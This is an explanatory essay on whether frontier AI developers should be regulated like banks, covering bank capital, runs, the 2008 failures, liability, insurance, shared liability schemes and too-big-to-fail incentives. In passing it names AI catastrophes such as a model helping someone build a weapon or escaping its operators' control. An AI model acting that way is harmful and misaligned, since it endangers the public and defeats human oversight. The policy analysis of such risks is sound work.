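# Bank regulation as a model for regulating catastrophic AI risk

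## How banks fail and what regulation does about it

Bank regulation is the set of rules, inspections and emergency powers that governments use to try to prevent bank failures and limit the damage when they happen. It protects people who never dealt with a bank as well as its customers, because one bank's collapse can cause others to fail, sharply reduce lending and put people out of work in industries outside finance.

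Some researchers and policymakers see a similar pattern in frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They worry that an AI system, or someone misusing one, could cause an AI catastrophe, meaning mass death, the collapse of critical infrastructure or a lasting loss of human control. They argue that if a developer's mistake could do that kind of harm to people who never used its product, the government should regulate the developer roughly as it regulates a large bank, imposing requirements long before anything goes wrong.

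### A bank with assets of 100

Banks fund themselves mostly with borrowed money. A bank might have assets of 100, made up of loans, bonds and a little cash, and owe 95 to depositors and other lenders. The remaining 5 is its capital, the part of its funding that belongs to the owners. Capital absorbs losses before any creditor loses money. It is not cash set aside, because the bank has already lent out or invested what the owners put in.

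| Change in the value of assets | Assets | Debts | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up 5% | 105 | 95 | 10 |
| None | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| Down 4% | 96 | 95 | 1 |
| Down 6% | 94 | 95 | −1 |

After a 4% fall the bank is battered but solvent: it could still sell everything and pay everyone. After a 6% fall it could not. (Actual rules multiply each asset by a factor for its riskiness before setting the capital it needs; the toy bank does without this.)

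In the top row, a 5% rise in assets doubles the owners' stake, while their loss is limited to the 5 they put in. Suppose the managers find a gamble with an even chance of adding 10 to the bank's assets or taking 15 away. On average, it reduces assets by 2.5. But the owners either gain 10 or lose 5, an average gain of 2.5, because the creditors bear the other 10 of the loss. Owners who care only about their own return should therefore take the bet.

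### Runs and forced sales

A solvent bank can still fail, because depositors can ask for their money today and the bank's loans may not come due for years. Suppose the toy bank holds 10 in cash and 90 in loans and bonds, and a rumour leads depositors to withdraw 30. The bank hands over its cash and has to raise another 20 by selling assets. If buyers pay full value, it ends the day with assets of 70, debts of 65 and its capital of 5 intact. But buyers who know that it must sell today will offer less. At a 20% discount, the bank has to give up assets worth 25 to raise 20, which leaves it with assets of 65, debts of 65 and no capital. Depositors can work this out too, so each has a reason to withdraw before the others, and the fear of a run can be enough to start one.

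The loss then spreads to other banks. Any bank that lent money to the first one may not get it back. A bank that had no dealings with the first can also lose money. If a second bank also has 5 of capital and holds 30 worth of the same bonds, a 20% fall in their market price costs it 6, which is more than its capital.

Much smaller losses can set off the same process. If the toy bank's assets fall by 1%, it has 99 of assets and 4 of capital, a ratio of about 4%. A supervisor or a nervous lender may insist on 5%. Unless the bank can find new capital, it has to sell 19 of its assets, leaving 80, to bring the ratio back to 5%. One bank can do that without moving prices much, but when every bank does it in the same month, the sales push prices down, which causes new losses and forces more sales.

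An externality is a cost of an activity that falls on people outside it and is not included in its price. The second bank's loss of 6 is an externality of the first bank's thin capital, and so is the loss of a worker's job when the employer cannot renew a loan. In finance, systemic risk is the risk that failures spread until the financial system stops serving the wider economy.

### Three failures in September 2008

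All of this happened in the United States in 2008. *Financial Regulatory Reform* (2013), by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, called the crisis of 2007 to 2009 the country's most severe banking crisis since the 1930s. *The Financial Crisis Inquiry Report*, by a bipartisan commission that Congress set up to find the causes, found that firms had packaged, repackaged and sold risky mortgages until trillions of dollars of them were spread throughout the financial system. When house prices fell, nobody could tell which firms would bear the losses.

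Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were the first to fail. They were shareholder-owned companies with government charters that bought or guaranteed mortgages so that lenders could keep lending. Together they owned or guaranteed more than $5 trillion of mortgages with capital of less than 2%, well under half the toy bank's margin. After other buyers withdrew in 2007, the country needed them more than ever, and their regulator, James Lockhart, loosened his limits on them while they were losing billions. In March 2008 he agreed to lower their capital requirement in return for a vague pledge to raise new capital, although he had told the parties in an email that the idea seemed "perverse" to him. Fannie raised the money, but Freddie did not. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission also recovered a message in which Fannie's chief executive, Daniel Mudd, described a race between "whether they need us more"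 and "if we hit the capital wall first".

The government took control of both companies over the weekend of September 6 and 7. A speaker at a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives later put the bailout at more than $190 billion. By May 2019, the companies had paid the Treasury $292 billion in dividends, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in Conservatorship* (2019).

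Lehman Brothers, an investment bank, filed for bankruptcy on September 15. EBSCO gives its assets as $639 billion and its debts as over $600 billion, so its margin was close to the toy bank's. Lehman had already made forced sales. The Economics Observatory reports that it sold assets at a discount or a loss in late 2007 and early 2008 to reduce its borrowing. Lenders such as JPMorgan Chase and Citigroup then demanded more collateral, which is property a borrower pledges against a loan. Knowledge at Wharton reports that Lehman had also moved $50 billion off its books to make its debts look smaller.

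People still disagree about whether Lehman was insolvent or only short of cash, as they did at the time. On the Friday before the bankruptcy, experts from the largest banks met at the Federal Reserve's offices in New York to decide what to do about the firm. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reports that they could not agree on whether it was solvent. Two days before the meeting, Lehman had published figures showing that it had more capital than a year earlier.

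The Reserve Primary Fund shows how a run spread after Lehman failed. It was a money market fund, a supposedly safe place to keep cash, and investors expected to get back every dollar they put in. Shafran's *Money Market Funds* puts its Lehman holdings at about $785 million out of nearly $63 billion, or 1.2%. A loss of 1.2% is small, but investors who withdrew at a full dollar per share would leave all of it to those who stayed. Crane Data reported that the fund shrank by $27.3 billion in two days, to $35.3 billion, and cut its share value to $0.97. By then, the same $785 million was 2.2% of the fund.

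AIG, one of the world's largest insurers, sold protection that it could not pay for. Its financial products unit dealt in credit default swaps, contracts in which the seller takes a regular fee and promises to cover the buyer's loss if a bond or loan defaults. Its sales of credit protection grew from $20 billion in 2002 to $533 billion in 2007, according to Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission figures reported in ThinkAdvisor's *Wall Street's Golden Goose* (2011). Insurance Journal's *What the Financial Crisis Commission Concluded About AIG’s Failure* (2011) reports the commission's conclusion that AIG sold the swaps without putting up initial collateral, setting aside capital reserves or hedging its exposure. The commission also believed that regulating the swaps as insurance would have prevented AIG from taking the risk.

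AIG could get into trouble even if few of the bonds defaulted. GAO explains that AIG had to hand over more collateral whenever the protected assets lost value or its own condition worsened, so each problem made the other worse. Goldman Sachs asked for another $3 billion in late October 2007 and got half of it. In November, according to ProPublica's *AIG's Downward Spiral*, AIG was still telling investors that it was "highly unlikely" to lose any money on the swaps. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission records that AIG lost still more cash from lending out its securities. The Federal Reserve stepped in on September 16, 2008, the day after Lehman's bankruptcy. The rescue grew to $182 billion, and Luhby (2010), in *AIG bailout spared Wall Street, watchdog says*, notes that every creditor and business partner was paid in full. The House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform (2010) counted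 $62.1 billion that went to the other parties to AIG's swaps. Those buyers had bought protection from a firm that was going to fail in exactly the event they had insured against, so they still carried risk they thought they had got rid of.

### What it cost people outside finance

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reports that output fell by nearly 5% between December 2007 and June 2009 and did not regain its earlier level until the third quarter of 2011. It also reports that unemployment peaked at around 10% in October 2009 and stayed above 8% for more than three years. The total cost is harder to estimate because it depends on what the economy would have produced without the crisis. The Congressional Budget Office put the shortfall at $5.7 trillion by 2018, assuming the economy would by then have caught up with its potential. If it never catches up, the loss could exceed $13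 trillion, according to GAO's reading of the research. *Costs of The Financial Crisis* (2014), by the campaign group Americans for Financial Reform, cites a similar estimate from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas of $6 trillion to $14 trillion, or $50,000 to $120,000 per household.

The same group cites official statistics for 8.7 million lost jobs, almost one worker in fifteen. Some of those jobs would have been lost in any recession. Pew's *The Impact of the September 2008 Economic Collapse* (2010) tries to isolate the crisis's effect by comparing job losses with the Congressional Budget Office's September 2008 forecast, and finds that 5.5 million more jobs were lost than expected. When the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission finished its work, more than 26 million Americans were out of work, could not find full-time work or had given up looking, and nearly $11 trillion of household wealth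 had vanished. The wealth figure probably overstates the damage, since house prices were inflated before the crisis. The commission heard from people such as Jeannie McDermott of Bakersfield, who had started a business refilling printer cartridges and could not make a living from it.

Such losses can last. One study that GAO cites found that workers who lost their jobs in the 1982 recession were earning 20% less than comparable workers 15 to 20 years later.

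The 2008 crisis cost more in lost output than in bailouts, although much of the public argument has been about the bailouts. The Treasury got more from Fannie and Freddie than it put in. Nobody repaid the lost output, and even the lower estimate of it is about thirty times the sum committed to AIG. McDermott had no contract with Lehman or AIG and no obvious way to claim damages from either.

### What regulators do about it

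Before 1933 the United States had a major banking crisis every 15 to 20 years. Congress then introduced federal deposit insurance, which removes depositors' reason to run because their money is safe even if the bank fails. But insured depositors also have no reason to check whether a bank is sound, and critics in 1933 predicted that reckless banks would attract deposits as easily as careful ones. This is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear part of the loss. So Congress paired the insurance with closer supervision. Harvard Magazine's *A risk-management plan to help prevent financial crises*, an essay written after the 2008 crisis, credits the combination with about fifty years free of major banking crises. The timing fits, though the essay acknowledges that there were many reasons for the calm.

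Supervisors today set capital requirements, examine banks on site, monitor them from outside, penalise violations and close banks that have become insolvent. A central bank also acts as lender of last resort, lending to solvent firms when nobody else will so that they don't have to sell assets at a discount like the toy bank's 20%. To do this well, it has to know which firms are solvent, and that Friday in New York the best-placed bankers in the country could not tell which ones were.

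Most of these tools are microprudential, meaning that they keep individual firms sound. Macroprudential rules address risks that build up across all firms together. The two can conflict. Making one weakened bank sell 19 of its assets to get back to 5% makes that bank safer, but giving every bank the same order starts a fire sale. One macroprudential remedy is to require more capital in good years, so that banks have some available to absorb losses in bad years.

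The three cases from September 2008 were an investment bank, an insurer and a pair of mortgage companies, not ordinary deposit-taking banks. They failed the way banks fail, but the rules for banks covered them only partly or not at all. Risk had been moving to such firms for years, as the assets of US securities firms grew from 1.6% of national output in 1980 to 22% in 2007. Harvard Magazine's essay therefore argued that regulators should identify in normal times the firms whose collapse would endanger the system, publish the list and hold those firms to stricter rules, instead of finding out during a crisis which ones they had to save.

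Congress adopted a version of this idea in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which created the Financial Stability Oversight Council. The council is a group of US regulators that monitors threats to the whole financial system and can place a nonbank company under the Federal Reserve's supervision. Internationally, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision writes common standards for supervising banks. Its members were central banks and regulators from 27 countries at the time of GAO's study, and many non-members also adopt its standards. The Financial Stability Board brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the major economies to monitor the global financial system and coordinate reform.

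People still disagree about what went wrong in 2008, and so about what AI regulation should copy from bank regulation. The commission itself split. In *Dissenting Statement*, Hennessey (2011) rejected as too simple the claims that too little or too much regulation caused the crisis. He blamed AIG's failure on ineffective supervision, but Fannie and Freddie's on policymakers' use of government power. Lockhart's emails partly support this. As Fannie and Freddie's dedicated regulator, he had capital rules and limits on growth in place, but he relaxed both under pressure because the country needed the companies to keep buying mortgages. Anyone who proposes regulating AI developers like banks therefore needs to specify which parts of bank regulation they mean.

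### Three things people call AI systemic risk

The phrase "systemic risk" has spread from finance to writing about AI, where it has several meanings. Financial regulators mostly use it for the risks of using AI in finance. If many banks and funds rely on similar models to decide whom to lend to or when to sell, they may all sell at once, as in the toy example. Investors use it for the financial fragility of the AI boom. Companies have borrowed to build data centres, and if revenue disappoints, the lenders could take heavy losses even when every AI system involved is harmless. The third meaning is catastrophe caused by AI systems themselves, as when a model helps someone make a weapon or escapes its operators' control.

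The subject here is catastrophe caused by AI systems. The other two matter only where they affect it, for instance where a developer's debts give the government a reason to keep the developer in business.

### The argument from banks to AI developers

Put as an argument, the comparison runs like this.

1. The owners of a frontier developer keep the gains from taking risks with powerful AI systems.
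2. If a risk turns into a catastrophe, most of the loss falls on outsiders, and it is more than the developer could ever pay.
3. The developer and its investors expect the government to rescue the firm if it gets into serious trouble, which weakens whatever reason for caution they had left.
4. Developers share risks, because they use similar methods and depend on the same suppliers, so several may fail together or one failure may set off others.
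5. Therefore the government should set rules before the event and enforce them, and should not rely on damages or repairs afterwards.

The 2008 crisis is evidence for all four premises in the case of banks. Shareholders in AIG profited from the swaps while they lasted, and millions of people with no stake in the company paid when the swaps failed. Marketplace's *Watchdog report criticizes $182 billion AIG bailout* (2010) reports that the panel reviewing the bailout for Congress said the bailout had signaled to markets that taxpayers would "pay any price" to save the largest institutions. Financial institutions also held the same mortgages. The evidence for AI developers has to be more indirect, because no AI catastrophe of the kind in question has happened.

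The premises of private gain and loss to outsiders are enough to make a case for rules that apply before any harm occurs. A chemical plant beside a town meets both conditions without resembling a bank. The expectation of rescue and the sharing of risks across firms make the case resemble banking in particular. If either of these is weak for AI, the case for such rules may well still hold, but other industries would be a better guide to what the rules should contain.

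The argument depends on somebody being able to measure the danger in advance. Bank supervisors start from a balance sheet, with centuries of accounting practice behind it, and still could not settle whether Lehman was solvent. The argument also depends on money being able to make up for the harm. Every loss in the toy bank is a sum of money, and the bank would have survived the 6% fall if it had started with 10 of capital instead of 5. AIG's creditors could be made whole because they stood to lose only money.

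## Harm larger than the firm can pay for

The toy bank's owners could gain from a losing gamble because of a legal rule called limited liability. Shareholders can lose what they paid for their shares, but creditors and victims cannot take the shareholders' houses or savings to cover the company's remaining debts. Shareholders of AI developers have this protection too. If a developer causes more damage than it can pay for, it goes bankrupt and the victims bear the rest of the loss.

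Lawyers and economists call a firm judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages a court could award. Its victims are not fully compensated, and the limit on what it can lose also changes how it behaves before any accident. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. That person will treat the accident as if it would cost $30,000, because that is the most he can lose.

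### Why a firm turns down a precaution worth taking

In Shavell's model, a firm spends x on precautions, and the probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises. An accident does harm h, and the firm has assets of y. The best level of precaution for society minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm:

x + p(x) × h

Suppose the firm must pay for any harm it causes, whether or not it was careless, a rule called strict liability. If it cares only about its average return, it minimises:

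x + p(x) × (the smaller of h and y)

The two formulas give the same result as long as the firm can pay for the harm. Once the harm, h, is larger than the most the firm can pay, y, the firm behaves as if the harm were only y, so it has no reason to take more care if the possible accident gets worse.

Suppose a developer has assets of $50 billion, and each year there is a 1% chance that its systems cause $1 trillion of damage. A precaution costing $2 billion a year would halve that chance. Expected damage would fall from $10 billion a year to $5 billion, so the precaution is well worth its cost to society. But the firm can lose only the $50 billion it has, which makes its own expected loss $0.5 billion a year. It declines the precaution because spending $2 billion a year would save it only $0.25 billion.

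| What the firm stands to lose | What the precaution saves it each year | Does it spend the $2 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $0.25 billion | No |
| $70 billion | $0.35 billion | No |
| $400 billion | $2 billion | Breaks even |
| $1 trillion | $5 billion | Yes |

Under a negligence rule, a firm is liable only if it took less than reasonable care. Shavell found that this makes the problem less severe, because a firm can avoid liability altogether by taking reasonable care. If a court would accept the $2 billion precaution as reasonable care, the developer can either spend $2 billion and owe nothing or skip the precaution and face an expected loss of 1% of its assets. It would then break even with $200 billion in assets instead of $400 billion, so a developer with $50 billion would still skip the precaution.

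In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) reviews studies of environmental damage and finds strong empirical support for the effect. He also notes that courts in practice judge due care mostly by what the industry already does, so an industry with low standards can keep its liability low.

A judgment-proof firm also has little reason to buy insurance. A fair premium for the full $1 trillion would be $10 billion a year, and $9.5 billion of that would cover losses that its victims would otherwise bear. In Shavell's model, a firm that cares only about its average return buys no insurance.

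The government could require full insurance cover. If the insurer could tell whether the firm had taken the precaution, taking it would lower the premium by $5 billion, so the firm would take it. In Shavell's example, a nuclear utility's insurer cannot tell how well the utility trains its operators, so the utility has less reason to train them once it is insured. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, describes the same trade-off and adds that requiring firms to hold assets or insurance may keep some poorer firms out of activities they ought to be allowed to pursue.

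### Who bears the loss

Depositors and lenders choose to deal with a bank, and they have protections that outsiders like Jeannie McDermott lack. Lenders can charge a risky bank more, ask for collateral or refuse to renew a loan, and deposit insurance covers most ordinary savers. These contracts make the bank pay something for its risks before anything goes wrong.

Nearly all victims of an AI catastrophe would be in McDermott's position. Someone who falls ill in an engineered epidemic never had the chance to charge the developer for the risk. At best, victims would have a legal claim afterwards, and they would have to show that the developer was responsible. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish this problem from insolvency. A "disappearing defendant", a term they trace to a 1983 paper by Summers, escapes liability because nobody catches it,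 even if it could pay. A developer could escape this way if nobody could trace an attack to its model.

Even if victims won in court, lenders with collateral could have first claim on the company's chips and data centres. Insurance would do little for victims who had no legal case. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argue that insurance probably won't make companies bear the costs they cause unless the law also makes them liable.

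The victims have no contract with the developer, so they cannot discipline it as a bank's lenders discipline a bank, and this strengthens the case for regulation. But a bank does much of its damage by failing, so keeping it solvent protects outsiders. The comparison is weaker here because a developer could cause a catastrophe while its finances were in excellent shape, and its bankruptcy would come afterwards. In this respect it is more like an oil driller or a chemical plant.

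### Where insurance stops

Trout puts the most that commercial insurers could cover at $20 billion. The largest single policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, seem to be in the low billions of dollars, but some companies combine several. US property and casualty insurers together have a surplus of about $1.1 trillion to cover all kinds of claims, so the $1 trillion accident in the example would use up nearly all of it.

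AI developers can't buy anything close to $20 billion of cover for a catastrophe. Trout thinks it almost certain that existing policies exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. From conversations with insurers, he concludes that a few might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover if the law required it, for about 6% to 10% of the limit. He expects that nobody would sell cover much above $500 million. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes filling the gap with catastrophe bonds, whose investors earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens.

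People also disagree about whether insurers would make developers safer. A post by the Institute for Law & AI contrasts Trout's argument with that of Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who think insurers are unlikely to price AI cover in a way that encourages firms to reduce risk. Trout's best evidence comes from nuclear power. A 1981 study found that insurers' premiums implied serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 years of operation. The latest government-commissioned estimate at the time was once in 20,000 years, and a 1992 review of actual accidents found the insurers closer to the truth. But before September 11, 2001, insurers typically included terrorism in standard commercial policies at no extra charge. Trout concludes that insurers are fairly good at pricing dangers they have thought of, but that unforeseen dangers can ruin them.

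### Testing the $20 billion figure

Trout then asked which developers could pay a $20 billion bill themselves. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, since each has hundreds of billions of dollars in net assets. He thought many startups could not, and he was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic. Using 2025 figures, he put OpenAI's value at $300 billion and Anthropic's at about $60 billion.

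OpenAI and Anthropic have both grown a lot since then. OpenAI is reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March (Reuters, September 2026, *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports*). Unnamed sources put its annual recurring revenue near $70 billion, which OpenAI has not confirmed (Axios, September 2026, *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*). A single source puts Anthropic's annual revenue run rate above $65 billion (Reuters, August 2026, *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*). If these figures are about right, $20 billion is less than four months' revenue for either company. Revenue is not profit, but the money OpenAI is trying to raise would cover a bill of that size. Trout's case is therefore stronger for $20 billion in harm than when he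 made it.

But Trout's $20 billion is an estimate of the largest possible insurance cover, which he used because he did not want to guess how large the harm might be. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) uses two disasters for scale. Hurricane Katrina did an estimated $125 billion of damage, and the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Paying for damage on Katrina's scale would take nearly two years of either company's revenue, and the pandemic's estimated cost is about 19 times OpenAI's March valuation.

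Victims could not collect a company's whole valuation, because it is based on expected future profits, and a company that has just caused a catastrophe may not have any. AIG's promises had the same weakness, since the crisis that triggered claims against it also reduced its ability to pay them.

The owners would still lose that value, which gives them a reason to take care that Shavell's model leaves out. Trout takes this point from the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric. If OpenAI's owners regarded all $852 billion as at stake, the precaution in the example would be worth about $4.3 billion a year to them, and they should buy it. If the possible damage were $16 trillion, halving a 1% risk of it would be worth $80 billion a year to society but still only $4.3 billion to the owners, who would turn down any precaution that cost more. A rich developer may therefore take fairly cheap precautions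 against a trillion-dollar accident and still do far too little about a larger one. Trout is right that $20 billion of insurance would barely change this, but the judgment-proof problem is still not minor.

### The race and the cost of research

Trout nevertheless thinks other problems matter at least as much. His gut feeling is that Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who run OpenAI and xAI, wouldn't act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash against accidents. His reason is that they believe they are in a race to build a technology that will decide humanity's future.

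This is only an intuition, and $80 billion is small compared with the cost of a pandemic. But a race can remove the incentive to take care even for a firm that could pay for all the harm it caused. Suppose the $2 billion precaution also delays a product, and $4 billion of profit goes to rivals instead. That profit only moves between firms, so the precaution still costs society $2 billion. But it costs the firm $6 billion, more than the $5 billion it would save even if it had the full trillion at stake.

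Competition pushes firms to fix faults that customers notice, such as a chatbot inventing facts, but preventing a rare catastrophe wins few customers. As evidence that developers neglect this prevention, Trout points to reports of developers rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities or running them only after release. He also cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts said safety research should get more priority.

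Another problem is that competitors can often copy the results of safety research. Economists call these benefits to others spillovers. Suppose five developers each pose the risk in the example, and research costing $10 billion a year would halve it for all of them. The research would save society $25 billion a year. But a developer that funded it alone would save only $5 billion, even if it could pay for all the harm it caused, so it would wait for someone else to fund it.

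Trout proposes requiring the few leading developers to buy at least about $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes. Ideally they would buy it from a mutual, an insurer they owned together, which could fund research that none of them would pay for alone. In earlier work he treated the judgment-proof problem as the main one, and he says his new conclusion surprised him. Under his new argument, insurance is useful even when the policy is tiny compared with the possible harm. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, though it did not fund the paper.

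### Making rivals pay the rest

Under Friedman's proposal for shared residual liability, the other frontier developers would have to cover the part of the loss that the firm at fault cannot pay. He takes the idea from state insurance guaranty associations, through which US insurers pay claims against an insurer that has failed. Each developer's share would depend on its risk, estimated by a formula that might include its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures US bank deposits, also uses risk formulas to decide what banks pay.

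In the example, the developer at fault pays $50 billion, leaving $950 billion unpaid. If the formula gave four rivals shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, they would owe $380 billion, $285 billion, $190 billion and $95 billion. A developer could reduce its share by becoming safer, but it could still lose a lot through a rival's carelessness. Friedman therefore expects developers to monitor one another, agree on safety practices and outside audits, and share tools for controlling AI systems. Developers know more about the technology than regulators do and can act faster. He suggests an explicit exemption from antitrust law so that they can cooperate without fear of prosecution.

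A developer might take more risks if its rivals are going to pay. Friedman mainly responds to this worry by making the firm at fault use up its own money first. He would consider exceptions for a firm worth keeping in business, perhaps because it was close to a breakthrough in safety, although these could encourage firms to expect a rescue. He also argues that firms afraid of a reckless rival would watch it more closely.

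But the rivals can run out of money too. If the five developers each have $50 billion, they can pay at most $250 billion between them, and paying it would bankrupt all five. Halving one developer's risk would then be worth $1.25 billion a year to the group, still less than the $2 billion it costs. The group would need at least $400 billion at stake to justify that cost, so whether the scheme works depends heavily on whether companies as rich as Alphabet and Microsoft belong to it. The scheme would also tie the developers' finances together, so an accident at one could bankrupt others that had done nothing wrong.

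### What nuclear operators did

The US nuclear industry has tried something similar. When the government first offered licences for commercial reactors, utilities largely stayed away because they could not get affordable insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to carry insurance and promised government money for losses beyond it. Insurers pooled their resources through American Nuclear Insurers to provide the cover. In 1975 Congress added a layer much like Friedman's, which required every operator in the country to contribute if a major accident caused losses greater than the insurance would cover.

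By Friedman's reasoning, the operators now had a strong reason to police one another. Trout objects that they did not set up an effective body to do so until after the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. He thinks it mattered that the 1975 scheme collected money only after an accident, whereas operators later began paying premiums in advance.

After the Three Mile Island accident, US nuclear plant operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and grades their operators. The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, sells policies only to the institute's members and uses its inspections when setting premiums. Trout considers this an unusually effective case of an industry regulating itself.

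The objection is fair, but it rests on evidence from one industry over four years. Three Mile Island also turned the public and regulators against nuclear power, and operators realised that another accident anywhere could ruin them all. They might have started policing one another without any change in how they paid for insurance. American Nuclear Insurers was already covering the operators when the accident happened, which is also a problem for Trout's argument. He grants that sceptics of insurance have a point, but replies that mutuals prevent losses better than insurers owned by outside investors.

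Nuclear operators learned from an accident that their industry survived. AI developers may not get that chance if their first disaster causes harm that no payment could repair. The operators' institute could also rely on a government regulator. The institute once forced out the chief executive of a company that owned a nuclear plant by leaking damaging information to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could revoke the company's licence.

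## Too big to fail and the expectation of rescue

The toy bank's owners could push losses onto its creditors, but creditors who expect this will charge more or refuse to lend. They have less reason to do either if they think the government will repay them. A firm is too big to fail if its collapse would do so much damage that people expect the government to prevent it. That expectation changes how the firm behaves long before any rescue, even if it never needs one.

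Commentators were already using the phrase "too big to fail" in 1975, when the US government rescued the aircraft maker Lockheed, according to Omarova (2019), in *The "Too Big to Fail" Problem*. The phrase became famous in 1984, when Continental Illinois, a large bank, nearly collapsed. As Lockheed's case shows, the term isn't limited to banks. Besides size, Omarova considers a firm's connections to other firms, its complexity and how easily another firm could do its job.

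### Why creditors don't believe the promise

Suppose a rescue would cost taxpayers 10 and a collapse would cost the economy 100. In calm times the government would like to announce that it will never pay for a rescue, because lenders would then watch the bank closely. Once the bank is failing, though, the announcement can do no more good, and the government must choose between losing 10 and losing 100. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve during the 2008 crisis, explained the rescues this way to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. Common Dreams (2026) quotes his testimony that the consequences of a disorderly failure "greatly outweigh the costs of avoiding the failure in some way".

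Creditors can make the same calculation, so they discount the promise. A law against bailouts helps only a little, because a legislature facing a loss of 100 can repeal it. Refusing one rescue might make the next refusal more believable, but in September 2008 the US government let Lehman fail and rescued AIG a day later. A more promising approach is to make the collapse less damaging. Resolution plans, in which a bank sets out in advance how it would be closed, are meant to do this.

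### What the expectation is worth

Suppose the toy bank, which owes 95, has a 2% chance of failing each year, and its creditors would lose 40% of their money if it did. They expect to lose 0.8% a year, so they add 0.8 percentage points to the interest rate, which costs the bank 0.76 a year. If they think there is a 75% chance that the government would repay them in full, they add only 0.2 points. The bank then saves 0.57 a year, which adds more than 11 percentage points to the return on its capital of 5.

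The expected rescue also makes it cheaper to take risks. If the bank doubles its chance of failure to 4%, creditors who expect no rescue will charge it another 0.76 a year, while creditors who count on a 75% chance of rescue will charge another 0.19. The owners get the gains from the riskier business but pay only a quarter of the extra interest they would owe if no one expected a rescue.

Economists call the saving an implicit subsidy. The government pays nothing for it in an ordinary year, and it doesn't appear in any budget. To measure it, researchers have to estimate what a bank would pay to borrow if nobody expected a rescue. They can compare the bond yields of large and small banks that look equally risky, or compare the credit ratings that some agencies give a bank with and without government support. They can also calculate a bank's chance of default from its share price and check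 whether lenders charge less than that risk would justify. This method uses share prices because rescues tend to protect shareholders less than lenders.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) combined such methods in its *Global Financial Stability Report* of April 2014 and estimated that in 2011 and 2012 the subsidy was worth up to $70 billion a year to the largest US banks and up to $300 billion a year to those in the euro area. In *Large Bank Holding Companies* (2014), GAO compared banks' bond yields, running 42 versions of the calculation for each year. In all 42 versions for 2008 and 2009, larger banks borrowed more cheaply than smaller ones of similar risk. In more than half of the versions for 2011 to 2013, the larger banks paid more.

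Those later years were calmer, which may explain part of the change. When GAO put crisis levels of credit risk into its models, many of them showed the advantage returning. The Financial Stability Board reviewed the reforms in 2021 and concluded that signs of moral hazard had moved in the right direction but gaps remained.

Meanwhile, the largest US banks had grown. Omarova reports that by the end of 2017 the top five bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks) held 48% of all bank holding company assets. At his confirmation hearing that year to lead the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell said the country no longer had any banks that were too big to fail, but many people disagreed. The measured subsidy has fallen, but nobody will know how far the expectation of rescue has fallen until another very large bank is in trouble.

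### Gambling for resurrection

A firm that is close to failing has an even stronger reason to take risks. Suppose a 4% fall in assets has left the toy bank with capital of 1, and its managers find a gamble with a 10% chance of adding 20 to the assets and a 90% chance of removing 10. The gamble loses 7 on average, so no sensible investor would take it with their own money.

| Capital before the gamble | If it pays off (10%) | If it fails (90%) | Owners' average capital afterwards | Do the owners want it? |
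|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 35 | 5 | 8 | No |
| 1 | 21 | 0 | 2.1 | Yes |

If capital were 15, the owners would turn the gamble down because they would bear the whole loss. If it were 1, the gamble would more than double the average value of their stake, because creditors would bear 9 of the 10 lost if it failed. Economists call taking such a gamble when capital is low "gambling for resurrection."

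A bank can keep gambling only if somebody keeps funding it, and insured depositors will stay when frightened lenders would leave. In the 1980s, US regulators let many insolvent savings and loan associations (small lenders that mostly made mortgages) stay open, and some of them put insured deposits into speculative property. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation later estimated that the whole crisis cost taxpayers about $124 billion.

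An AI developer running out of money could gamble by releasing a powerful model before it had finished testing, or by moving staff from safety research to a product that might save the company. It could do either without a bailout if investors were willing to fund one last attempt. Some evidence from other industries suggests that firms in financial trouble cut back on safety. Trout treats financial distress as a separate reason for taking too little care. He cites, among other studies, a 1990 paper by the economist Nancy Rose, which found that less profitable airlines, particularly small ones, tended to have more accidents.

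An early rescue that replaces the managers can stop a desperate firm from gambling, which complicates the case against rescue. The danger arises when the expectation of rescue keeps the firm funded and the government waits too long to step in.

### Three kinds of rescue for an AI developer

Writers on AI bailouts often confuse three kinds of government help. The government might give a cash rescue to a developer that cannot pay its bills. It might provide a liability shield, by capping the damages a developer owes or agreeing to pay them itself. Or it might pay for disaster relief after an AI system has hurt people, whether or not the developer survives. Trout uses the term "charity hazard" for the loss of care that results when people expect government help and aren't charged for it in advance.

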